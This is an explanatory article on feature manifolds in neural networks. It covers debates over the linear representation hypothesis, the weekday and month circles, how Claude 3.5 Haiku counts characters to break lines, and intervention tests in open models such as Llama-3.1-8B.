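# Feature manifolds: curved representations in neural networks and the limits of the linear picture

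## Directions, circles and curves: what the linear picture claims

A feature manifold is a curve or surface in a neural network's internal state space along which one variable, such as the day of the week, changes smoothly. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies what trained networks compute and how they store the information they use. Most researchers in the field have worked from a simpler picture, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores each concept as a direction in its state space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Over the same period, several groups reported concepts that lie on circles, spirals and other curves instead. Whether those curves contradict the hypothesis depends a good deal on what "linear"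 means.

### Inside a transformer

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, and activation space is the space of all such points at one layer. Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and update one vector per token, the residual stream, at each layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as starting with a learned vector for the token. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of that initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

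Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. A head computes a "query" vector for the current token and a "key" vector for each token it can draw on. The dot product of the query and each key determines how much the head takes from that token. A separate output map determines what it copies. Layers of neurons between the attention layers transform each token's vector separately.

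Researchers often use two tools to study these vectors. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict some variable from the activations. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most. Plotting the activations along the top two or three of these directions shows as much of the variation as any linear projection into that many dimensions can.

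### The hypothesis as a formula

The linear picture began with word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the intuition into a definition. In slightly simplified notation:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here x is the activation vector, each aᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, and zᵢ is that feature's intensity on the current input. Almost all the intensities are zero on any given input, because a sentence touches on few of the things a model can represent. The intensities may depend on the input in complicated ways, since only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

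Elhage and colleagues argued that we should expect networks to represent features as directions because linear maps make up the vast majority of a network's arithmetic, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step. They thought non-linear storage was possible but generally inefficient.

The number of features m can exceed the number of dimensions d, a situation called superposition. A space of many dimensions has room for far more *almost* perpendicular directions than perpendicular ones. Each active feature registers faintly as several others, but this interference stays low as long as few features are active together.

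Superposition leaves researchers with a practical problem. The directions need not line up with individual neurons, and nobody has a list of them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to learn the list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a second network to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of unit-length directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

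The encoder matrix Wₑ and the offsets b and bₑ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or positively on. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

averaged over many activations. The squared term penalises bad reconstruction, the sum penalises activity, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. For a layer of 512 neurons they used 8 billion activations and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions.

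The linear hypothesis is built into every part of this design: the directions are fixed, each has one intensity, and only a few are active at once. An SAE will return a list of directions whatever shape the data has, even a curve, so a good reconstruction does not by itself show that the network computes with those directions. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether features are what a model is made of or a convenient description after the fact.

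### From rays to manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, generalise the formula by letting each concept occupy a shape of its own:

x = Σ pᵢ, with pᵢ a point on the manifold Mᵢ

The sum runs over the few concepts active on the input, and each Mᵢ is a feature manifold in this sense. If every manifold is a ray, a half-line starting at zero, then pᵢ is a multiple of a fixed direction aᵢ, and the model reduces to the linear formula. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to prove results and do not claim that real networks obey it. They note that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has established that real activations meet the strict geometric definition.

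Weekdays make the simplest example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the seven days arranged in order around a circle in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In an idealised version, number the days from t = 0 for Monday to t = 6 for Sunday and take two perpendicular unit vectors u and v. Each day then sits at

p(t) = r cos(2πt/7) u + r sin(2πt/7) v

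A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 because one number, the angle, specifies any point on it. Its embedding dimension is 2 because it fits in a plane but not in a straight line. That plane is a small part of an activation space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The gap between intrinsic and embedding dimension can be larger. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the count of characters in a line of text along a curve that also has intrinsic dimension 1 but twists through about six dimensions.

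### Three claims under one word

People who call a representation linear may mean that each feature has one direction, that features add, or that a linear probe can read a variable. The weekday circle has very different implications for each of these claims.

The claim of one direction per feature fails. Projecting the idealised circle onto u puts Tuesday and Sunday at the same point, because their cosines are equal. Other lines avoid exact ties, but none keeps every day next to both of its neighbours. Counting the cosine and the sine as two separate features does not save the claim, because Engels and colleagues define a multidimensional feature as reducible only if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split this way, but the two coordinates of a circle do not, since knowing one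 fixes the other up to its sign, however one turns the axes.

Circular features can be added together with linear ones in the usual way. If a sentence mentions both Tuesday and Paris, the activation can be the sum of the Tuesday point on the circle and a Paris vector. The circle's plane should be nearly perpendicular to the directions of other features, just as ordinary feature directions should be to each other, because otherwise the features interfere. Engels and colleagues split the traditional hypothesis into two claims, that features are one-dimensional lines and that activations are sparse sums of features. They dispute only the first and keep a version of the second in which small subspaces replace single directions.

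Linear readability depends on what the probe has to predict. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced points on a circle, they form the corners of a convex heptagon. A straight line can separate any corner from the other six, so a linear classifier can identify the day without error. But the best linear prediction of the day's number, from 0 to 6, explains only about two-thirds of the variance, because no linear function can increase steadily around the circle and then drop back to its starting value.

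Lee and colleagues recount a similar case involving a model trained on Othello games. Probes were only 62 to 75% accurate at classifying a piece as black or white, but 99% accurate at classifying it as "mine" or "yours". The representation had seemed non-linear because piece colour was the wrong variable to probe for. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a feature lies along a single line because a linear probe predicts it well. Gurnee and colleagues stress that the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku does not lie along a single line, although a linear probe predicts it with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect).

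Even when features add linearly, a linear probe may not be able to read them, although people have often treated the two properties as equivalent. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose that at most k out of m features are active at once and that the activation is exactly their linear sum. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of dimensions needed to recover the features grows roughly in proportion to k if any decoding method is allowed, but roughly with k² if the decoder must be a linear probe. They also showed that the vector used to read a feature need not point the same way as the vector that represents it. A good probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, which may tilt it well away from the direction of the feature it reads.

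Even when a probe can read a variable from a representation, later layers may not use it. Lee and colleagues insist on separating these two questions. No probe can determine whether later layers use the variable. To test that, researchers have to intervene by altering the activations and observing the output.

### Does a circle refute the hypothesis?

After Engels and colleagues first circulated their results, Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 definition, conceded in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers linearity much the deeper idea and divides it into two properties, Composition as Addition (features combine by summing) and Intensity as Scaling (a stronger instance of a feature is a longer vector). He argues that most interpretability work can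 adapt with little change if some features are multidimensional, but that if features do not add and scale, "it's back to the drawing board".

On this view, a manifold is a continuous family of rays, one for each value of the variable. A researcher who probes only for Tuesday still finds a direction, which is Tuesday's ray. Continuity would make the family a single feature. Olah gives the example of "midnight on Tuesday". A representation of it lying between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence for one continuous object rather than seven directions that happen to occur together.

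Olah's definition excludes some curves. If scaling a vector changes only how strongly the feature is present, then the whole manifold must shrink to a common zero point, up to a fixed offset, and the feature's value can change only with the angle. A curve with two different values on the same ray, one further out than the other, would fail this test. The real weekday data fit rather well. Engels and colleagues found that the circle's radius tracks intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Olah put all this forward tentatively and was unsure, for instance, whether linear readability should be a third requirement.

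Critics of the linear picture usually argue against a narrower version of it. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire uses "linear" for models in which a concept is a direction and its intensity is the magnitude along it, though it grants that other principled definitions allow curved geometry. The weekday circle is a clear counterexample to the linear picture in this narrower sense. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects, so there is no single hypothesis to refute. Claims about lines and claims about planes both concern linear structure, because any invertible linear change of coordinates turns lines into lines and planes into planes, but the circle counts only against the claim about lines.

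A good part of the dispute is therefore over a word, and the rest is about how the directions are arranged. Bhalla and colleagues point out that distances along these curves carry meaning, with similar values lying close together, and a theory based only on directions leaves that out. Addition and scaling describe how a Tuesday vector combines with others, but they don't require Tuesday's ray to lie next to Wednesday's.

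The generous reading can become too hard to refute. Lee and colleagues make this complaint about the claim that *some* features are linear, which they call the weak hypothesis, following a distinction of Smith's. A defender can dismiss any counterexample as not one of the "some". They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim. A similar worry applies to sums of manifolds. With no limit on a manifold's dimension, a single manifold could contain every activation, and the formula would be trivially true. The formula is informative only to the extent that the manifolds are low-dimensional and few are active together.

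The strong hypothesis, that *all* features are linear, can fail, and one counterexample doesn't involve circles. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studied gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep everything in a single state vector. The task was to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. In the smallest networks, the researchers found no separate subspace for each position. Instead, these networks stored the token at each position at its own scale, so the same direction at a different magnitude meant a different position. The paper calls these layered states "onion representations".

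To test this, they tried to swap one stored token for another by editing the state. In networks with 48 or 64 dimensions, swapping the contents of a linear subspace never worked, but adding the difference between the two tokens' vectors, scaled for the position, worked 83% and 87% of the time, respectively. This conflicts with Intensity as Scaling, since length here encodes position. Addition holds up better, because the successful edit is itself an addition. With 1,024 dimensions the subspace swap succeeded every time, which suggests that these networks resort to the magnitude code when they have too few dimensions.

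## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters and breaks lines

Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the number of characters since the last line break along a curve, whereas those small recurrent networks stored a token's position as a magnitude. In an October 2025 study, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model builds this count, compares it with the width of the text and uses the result to end a line. The study is the most detailed account of a feature manifold in use, but it covers only one model. Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*) and retired it in February 2026 (*Model deprecations*).

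### The task

Emails, source code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. A model that continues such text has to predict the line breaks as well as the words, but it receives each token as an ID number that doesn't show the token's length. In the researchers' running example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the text stops 42 characters into a line, after the words "also called". If the sentence is about element 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. If it is about element 13, the next word is "aluminum", which with the space before it would take the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a newline.

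The researchers took varied prose and replaced its line breaks with new ones, each at the last word boundary that fit within a chosen width, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicts newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

The team first tried probing and editing activations, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong variables. They had not separated the current character count from the line width, and they did not expect the model to store the width only at newline tokens. They found the right variables with an attribution graph, which maps how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. The features came from a 10-million-feature crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but shares one dictionary across several layers. In the graph, features for the current character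 count and the line width feed features for the number of characters remaining. These combine with features for the expected next word to raise or lower the probability of a newline.

### A curve for the count

To see how the model stores the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 2 separately for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among these 150 average vectors. In those six dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three and a more complicated twist in the other three. A linear probe can still read the count from this curve, much as you can locate someone on a spiral staircase by their height alone.

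Ten crosscoder features cover the curve. Each is active over one range of counts. The ranges widen as the count grows, and they overlap so that about two features are active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. The representation is somewhat blurred after layer 1, where probes trained to predict the exact count had a root mean squared error of five characters, about the length of an average token.

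Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between resolution and space. If the model placed the counts at equal intervals along one direction, the interval would have to exceed the noise, so the vector for 150 would be enormously longer than the vector for 1. Transformers handle such a wide range poorly, and they usually rescale each vector to a standard size before passing it to a layer. After rescaling, the vectors differ only in angle, and the points of a straight line span at most 180 degrees, however long the line is.

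Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would solve the resolution problem, but it would use 150 dimensions to store one number, leaving less room for other features. Count 42 would also be no more similar to 43 than to 142, so an error of one character would change the input to later layers as much as an error of a hundred. A curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant ones separate, and all its vectors can have roughly the same length.

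### Ringing

Because of this compromise, as two counts get further apart, the similarity between their vectors in Haiku falls, becomes negative, and then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, a term from signal processing, and explain it with a Fourier series, which represents a function as a sum of waves.

Imagine N points around a circle, and suppose that each should resemble its near neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others. The desired similarity S depends only on the distance d between two points, so it is a sum of cosines:

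S(d) = c₀ + c₁ cos(2πd/N) + c₂ cos(4πd/N) + c₃ cos(6πd/N) + …

Each cosine takes up two dimensions because it is the similarity between points on a circle in its own plane. A narrow peak needs many cosines, which reinforce each other at d = 0 and cancel elsewhere. With only a few dimensions, the best approximation keeps only the cosines with the largest coefficients. These no longer cancel fully away from the peak, which leaves ripples, called ringing, on either side of it. A single circle has no ringing because similarity keeps falling until the opposite point.

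The researchers also produced this pattern in a simulation that used no Fourier analysis. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with two rings. In three dimensions, the curve resembled the seam of a baseball, a shape that earlier studies had found for colours, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century.

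The rippled curve is optimal for a pattern of similarity that Gurnee and colleagues chose. This makes it a good solution to a plausible problem, but doesn't establish that training produced it for that reason. The theory still fits the real data closely. Fourier components ignore the widening at higher counts, yet they explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. The theory also predicts more ringing around sharper peaks, and the secondary rings do grow as the peaks narrow from layer 0 to layer 3.

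### Rotating one curve onto another

The model stores the line width at newline tokens, on a curve much like the one for the character count. It has to compare the count with the width to compute how close the line is to its end. An attention head is well suited to this comparison because its query comes from the current token, which encodes the count, and its key comes from the newline, which encodes the width.

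The researchers located the relevant heads with a method that *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a few months earlier. If the vectors at two tokens are sums of features, a head's attention score between those tokens is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, and researchers can rank the pairs by how much they contribute. In the line-breaking graph, the top query feature represented a current count of 35–50 characters, and the top key feature represented a previous line of 40–60 characters. The method explains a head's score for each earlier token, but Kamath and colleagues note that it doesn't directly explain how those tokens compete for the head's attention.

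An idealised version shows what such a head computes. Place count i on a circle at the angle 2πi/200, so that counts up to 150 fill three-quarters of the circle and the two ends stay apart. Place width k at 2πk/200 on the same circle. If the head rotates the count forward by five characters, or 9 degrees, before taking the dot product, the score is

s(i, k) = cos(2π(i + 5 − k)/200)

The score peaks when exactly five characters remain. Because it depends only on the difference k − i, one rotation works for lines of any width. But the peak is very broad. On a line of width 50, the score is 1 at count 45 and still 0.81 at count 25, when half the line remains.

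The peak becomes sharper if we add a second circle, on which the points go round five times as fast, and average the two cosines. This circle is the fifth harmonic in Fourier terms, and the head has to turn it by 45 degrees to make the same shift of five characters. The score at count 25 drops to about −0.1. But at count 5 the fast circle has gone through a full turn and matches again, so the score rises back to about 0.65, an effect called ringing.

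| Count on a line of width 50 | One circle | With the fifth harmonic | Product of plain numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 250 |
| 25 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 1,250 |
| 35 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 1,750 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,250 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 2,500 |

The last column shows what an attention head could compute if the model stored the character count and line width as plain magnitudes. A dot product would multiply them, and the product would rise steadily with the count, without a peak near the boundary. A threshold on the product wouldn't work either, because the product is 2,250 both at count 45 on a line of width 50, with 5 characters left, and at count 25 on a line of width 90, with 65 left.

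Measurements of the real head match the idealised picture quite well. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then Gurnee and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. The boundary head's query and key maps raise the similarity to almost 1, and the best match for each width is then a slightly smaller count. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern. The real scores also ring, but the softmax, which exponentiates scores to turn them into attention weights, suppresses the weaker matches.

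This trick requires a linear map that slides the curve along itself. The Fourier curve has one, because rotating each of its circles by the right amount moves every point to the next, and the curve in Haiku behaves the same way. Ringing alone does not guarantee such a map, and most sharply bent curves, including those in the simulation, don't have one.

### Several heads for one distance

A single head can give the same score for two different numbers of remaining characters. In the idealised example, a head that peaks with five characters left scores the same at zero and at ten. A second head that peaks at fifteen separates those cases, scoring 0.89 at zero and 0.99 at ten. Gurnee and colleagues found the same arrangement in Haiku, where boundary heads usually come in sets of about three per layer, each with its own offset. Of the three heads they examined, one has similar outputs at 5 and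 17 characters remaining, another varies most between 10 and 20, and the third varies most between 5 and 15.

Each head's output lies almost on a line, but the sum of the three outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with the distances spread evenly along it. For distances under 40, those two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in the model's representation of characters remaining. This curve needs fewer dimensions than the one for the character count because it covers a smaller range. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there had to be others, since one head could not produce the curve.

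### Whether the next word fits

The boundary heads don't take the next word into account. Later in the network, the model combines their estimate with a prediction of that word. On the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature in the graph is active when the next word would overrun the line. Its two largest inputs are a boundary feature and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum". Other features lower the probability of a newline when the next word would just fit.

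To study the geometry, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations about 90% of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and each length of next token, from 1 to 15. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and their curves bend only moderately. Suppose aᵢ is the vector for i characters remaining and bⱼ the vector for a next token of length j. Because the subspaces hardly overlap, one can choose a single direction w that falls with i in the first and rises with j in the second:

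w · (aᵢ + bⱼ) ≈ j − i

The line should break when this is positive, so a plane separates "break" from "continue". The linear picture is nearly adequate for this last step, since the model only has to add two vectors and measure the sum along one direction.

On real text, the plane reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranks a random place where the line should break above a random place where it should not 91% of the time. Some of the error comes from reducing the activations to three dimensions and some from Haiku's mistakes about the next word. The plane also needs a single candidate word. A more thorough mechanism would add up the probabilities of all words too long for the line and move the total to the newline. Haiku does not seem to work that way, because its predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from those on the same text without line breaks.

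### How early heads build the count

The model has to assemble the count from the lengths of individual tokens, which already lie on a rough circle in the initial token vectors. In Gurnee and colleagues' simplest model of the process, one attention head gives all its attention to the last newline by default, and each later token takes away a small share α. If the newline contributes nothing and every other token contributes a vector v scaled by its length, then after tokens of lengths ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the head's output is

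α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ)v

This is exactly proportional to the character count, but it works only for lines of up to 1/α tokens and produces a straight line.

The heads in Haiku's first layer share the counting, and each makes a cruder estimate. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head attends only to the newline and pushes the estimate towards 5–20 characters and away from 30–80. After that it spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Once the newline gets no attention, the head's default estimate is about 40 characters, roughly eight tokens of five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long. While its attention is split between the newline and other tokens, it mixes the two estimates in proportion to the attention each gets.

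Other heads switch over at different points in the line. Each head's output lies nearly along a straight ray, but the staggered switches make their sum turn from one direction to another, forming a curve. A single head cannot add much curvature because it can only take weighted averages of its inputs and map them linearly. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93. The heads in the second layer use the token lengths to refine this estimate, and eleven heads across the two layers reach 0.97.

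This account leaves out the layers of neurons, although they have a noticeable effect on the count. The researchers set them aside because attention had four times as much effect.

### Testing the mechanism

Most of this evidence is correlational, so the researchers also altered the activations while the model ran. In one experiment, they deleted the count subspace at a single early layer and compared the effect with that of deleting a random subspace of the same size. The model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a newline. Deleting a subspace can also damage other features that share it, but Gurnee and colleagues consider that less likely here because the count is active on almost every token.

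Their more precise test replaced one count with another. At the end of the aluminum prompt they subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for some other count c:

x′ = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this at three adjacent early layers, for the last two tokens, and tried a range of values for c. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model broke the line. The same kind of substitution also worked on the two-dimensional representation of characters remaining. These results are strong evidence that the model uses these subspaces, but weaker evidence that the curve itself matters, because every substituted point lay on the curve and a straight path through the same six dimensions might have worked as well.

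In the last test, the researchers tried to fool the model. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in records of code changes they attend to the string "@@", after which a line's text may begin. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended partly to the new string, and the model stopped predicting the newline. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately from its original 0.79. A few lowered it severely, and most of these looked like code or delimiters. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads generally lowered the probability more. The effect also appeared in prompts that asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. This supports the account of which heads count and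 where they start, but it isn't evidence that the model represents the count on a curve, because the same results would follow from any theory in which those heads measure from the newline.

### What the study leaves unexplained

Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model determines the line width when previous lines differ slightly in length. It might use the longest line or an average weighted towards recent lines. They also left open how the model handles uncertainty in its character count, documents whose width changes, next words that span several tokens, and special cases such as Markdown links. They explained the parts of the computation that concern meaning, such as predicting "aluminum", using only features, with no geometric description.

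The researchers chose line-breaking partly because the model does it well, and they suspect that this is why the mechanism was so clean. The mechanism may therefore not be typical. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in several open models. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) found only a partial match for other ordered quantities.

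One of the line-width heads does more than the case study describes. In *HeadVis*, a later Anthropic team, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), examined this head on ordinary text and found two behaviours with no obvious connection to line length. The head links the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split, and it links the two parts of years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had not seen this cut-off in the head's attention patterns or feature interactions.

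## Tests in open models: do the curves drive behaviour?

Outside researchers cannot read the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they have looked for a similar counting curve in models whose weights anyone can download. They can find the curve easily, but showing that a model's behaviour depends on the curve's shape is much harder. Most of the evidence for such a dependence, or against it, comes from 2026 experiments on one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

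### The counting curve outside Claude

T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and studied models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. GPT-2 models predicted a newline at 12 to 20% of the places that needed one, and Gemma-2 models at 71 to 78%. Size does not explain the gap, since Pythia-410m reached 64% and the much larger GPT-2 XL only 20%. T-Tech suspects that the content and formatting of the training data matter more.

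A linear probe for the character count reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. The best layer was usually between the third and the sixth, somewhat later than in Haiku. The curve also took up fewer dimensions than in Haiku. Three principal components captured 94 to 98% of the variance among the average activations in every model except GPT-2, whereas in Haiku it took six to capture 95%.

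A model can place line breaks poorly even when a probe can read the count from it. Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m have nearly the same probe score (0.74 and 0.72), but the smaller model gets 36% of newlines right and the larger one 64%. Perhaps the smaller model lacks a later step, such as comparing the count with the line width.

### Waves that the method produces

A standard objection to plots like these is that principal component analysis of smoothly varying signals gives components that oscillate, even when nothing in the data does. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses this result, which is from Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations".

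Suppose we compute one average activation for each count from 1 to 150, and the similarity between two averages depends only on how far apart their counts are, as in the account of ringing. Principal component analysis returns the eigenvectors of the table of similarities, which are then approximately sines and cosines, and the slowest waves usually explain the most variance. Anything that drifts gradually over a line would therefore produce waves, whether or not the model uses it to count.

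One of T-Tech's own measurements fits this objection well. In the plane of the top two components, the average activation makes a full turn every 154.7 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 in Qwen3-8B and 155.1 in Gemma-2-9B, all close to the line length of 150 characters. Three companies are unlikely to have trained the same period into their models, and it is more plausible that the waves fit the range that T-Tech sampled. Repeating the analysis on the same activations, using only counts up to 100, would test this. The period would stay near 155 if it belongs to the model and shrink if it comes from the method.

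The curve is real despite this objection. Principal component analysis only chooses axes, so if three of them capture 97% of the variance, the averages lie close to a smooth curve in three dimensions. It remains doubtful whether the model uses the waves as a code, as the boundary heads in Haiku appear to.

Much the same algebra may explain where the curves come from. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn only from how often words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the result that these embeddings encode the top eigenvectors of a matrix with entries close to

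log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together and Pᵢ is the probability of word i. If the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, the eigenvectors are again sines and cosines. The months then form a circle, and historical years, which don't wrap around, form an open curve with ripples. The proof covers word embeddings only, but the predicted shapes also match the activations of large language models. The month circle even survived when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of one month with another, because words like "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, such as those that relate musical chords.

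*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests why a network might benefit from the extra dimensions. If a value z is represented on a straight line, a linear map can only rescale and shift it. If the representation is a curve that also has coordinates proportional to z² and z³, the next layer can compute any cubic function of z in one linear step.

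The statistical account doesn't require the network to use the curve. A word embedding has a month circle although it never does calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 also has one, but Engels and colleagues found that it solved only 10 of 144 month problems and 8 of 49 weekday problems. Finding a curve is therefore poor evidence that a model uses it.

### Deleting the count and moving the target

The crudest intervention is to delete the curve's dimensions. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the counting helix in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B and removed the three dimensions that contain it. Line-break errors rose sharply at every width they tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. Line breaking in Llama evidently depends on what is in those dimensions, but the result would be the same if the count were stored there in some other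 shape.

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), two of whom had worked on the Haiku study, looked for a similar mechanism in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model for sentences of a set number of words and found three attention heads in layer 18 that refer back to the requested length. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, another around the middle and the third just before the end, much like the staggered boundary heads in Haiku.

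The model can also infer a length from context. The researchers gave it two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, and had it predict where a third would end. They then patched the run at the closing marks of the first two strings, copying in activations from runs on prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. After patching, the model usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length.

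The swap shows where the model stores the target length, but the evidence about the shape of that representation is observational. The heads' queries and keys lie on matching curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku. The heads' outputs also signal an approaching end in many other kinds of text, including tweets, DNA sequences and the cells of plain-text tables.

### Swapping days on the circle

The circle of weekdays allows a sharper test, because there are only seven values and each has a known place. Engels and colleagues first had to show that the circle was more than two ordinary features side by side. They converted their definition of an irreducible feature into two scores for a cloud of points f in a plane:

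S = min I(a; b)

M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²])

S is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates a and b over all rotations of the plane, so it is near zero if some rotation makes them independent. M is the largest share of points that any projection v, with any offset c, places close to zero (ε was 0.1). M is high if the cloud consists of parts that are rarely active together. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. Among 1,000 candidate groups of directions from GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years all ranked in the top 28. Both scores are matters of degree, and they describe only how the points are distributed.

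The interventions used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems correctly, while Llama answered 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find the plane in which the day tokens form a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point on that circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day, even though only two coordinates carried information about the day.

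They also tried points off the circle, at radii from zero to twice the normal one. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. This would happen if the model reads an angle, but it would also happen with a simpler mechanism, in which later layers hold seven fixed directions, one for each day, and select the one with the largest dot product. That selection also depends only on the angle, but it doesn't use the fact that Tuesday is next to Wednesday.

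Phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" provide better evidence for a continuous feature. In Mistral, their activations shift along the circle towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. This resembles the "midnight on Tuesday" case that Olah proposed as a test, although here the researchers only observed the activations.

### August plus six is fourteen

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. If a model represents months on a circle, the more obvious method would be to rotate the circle by half a turn.

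They searched for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts with predictable effects. At the last token of the prompt, the month and the number to be added can be swapped separately until layer 18, where the answer appears. If the model were computing the answer by rotating the month circle, the circle should be visible at that token in layer 18. Probes found the circle at the token that names the starting month, but at the last token they found no circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

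Patching showed that the subspace instead held the ordinary sum. When the researchers copied it from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced 14. Llama gave the expected sum in over 60% of such swaps, counting cases where it answered 114 instead of 14, and it never gave a month. The sums 9 and 21 also remained distinct at this stage, although both lead to September, so the model had not yet reduced them modulo 12.

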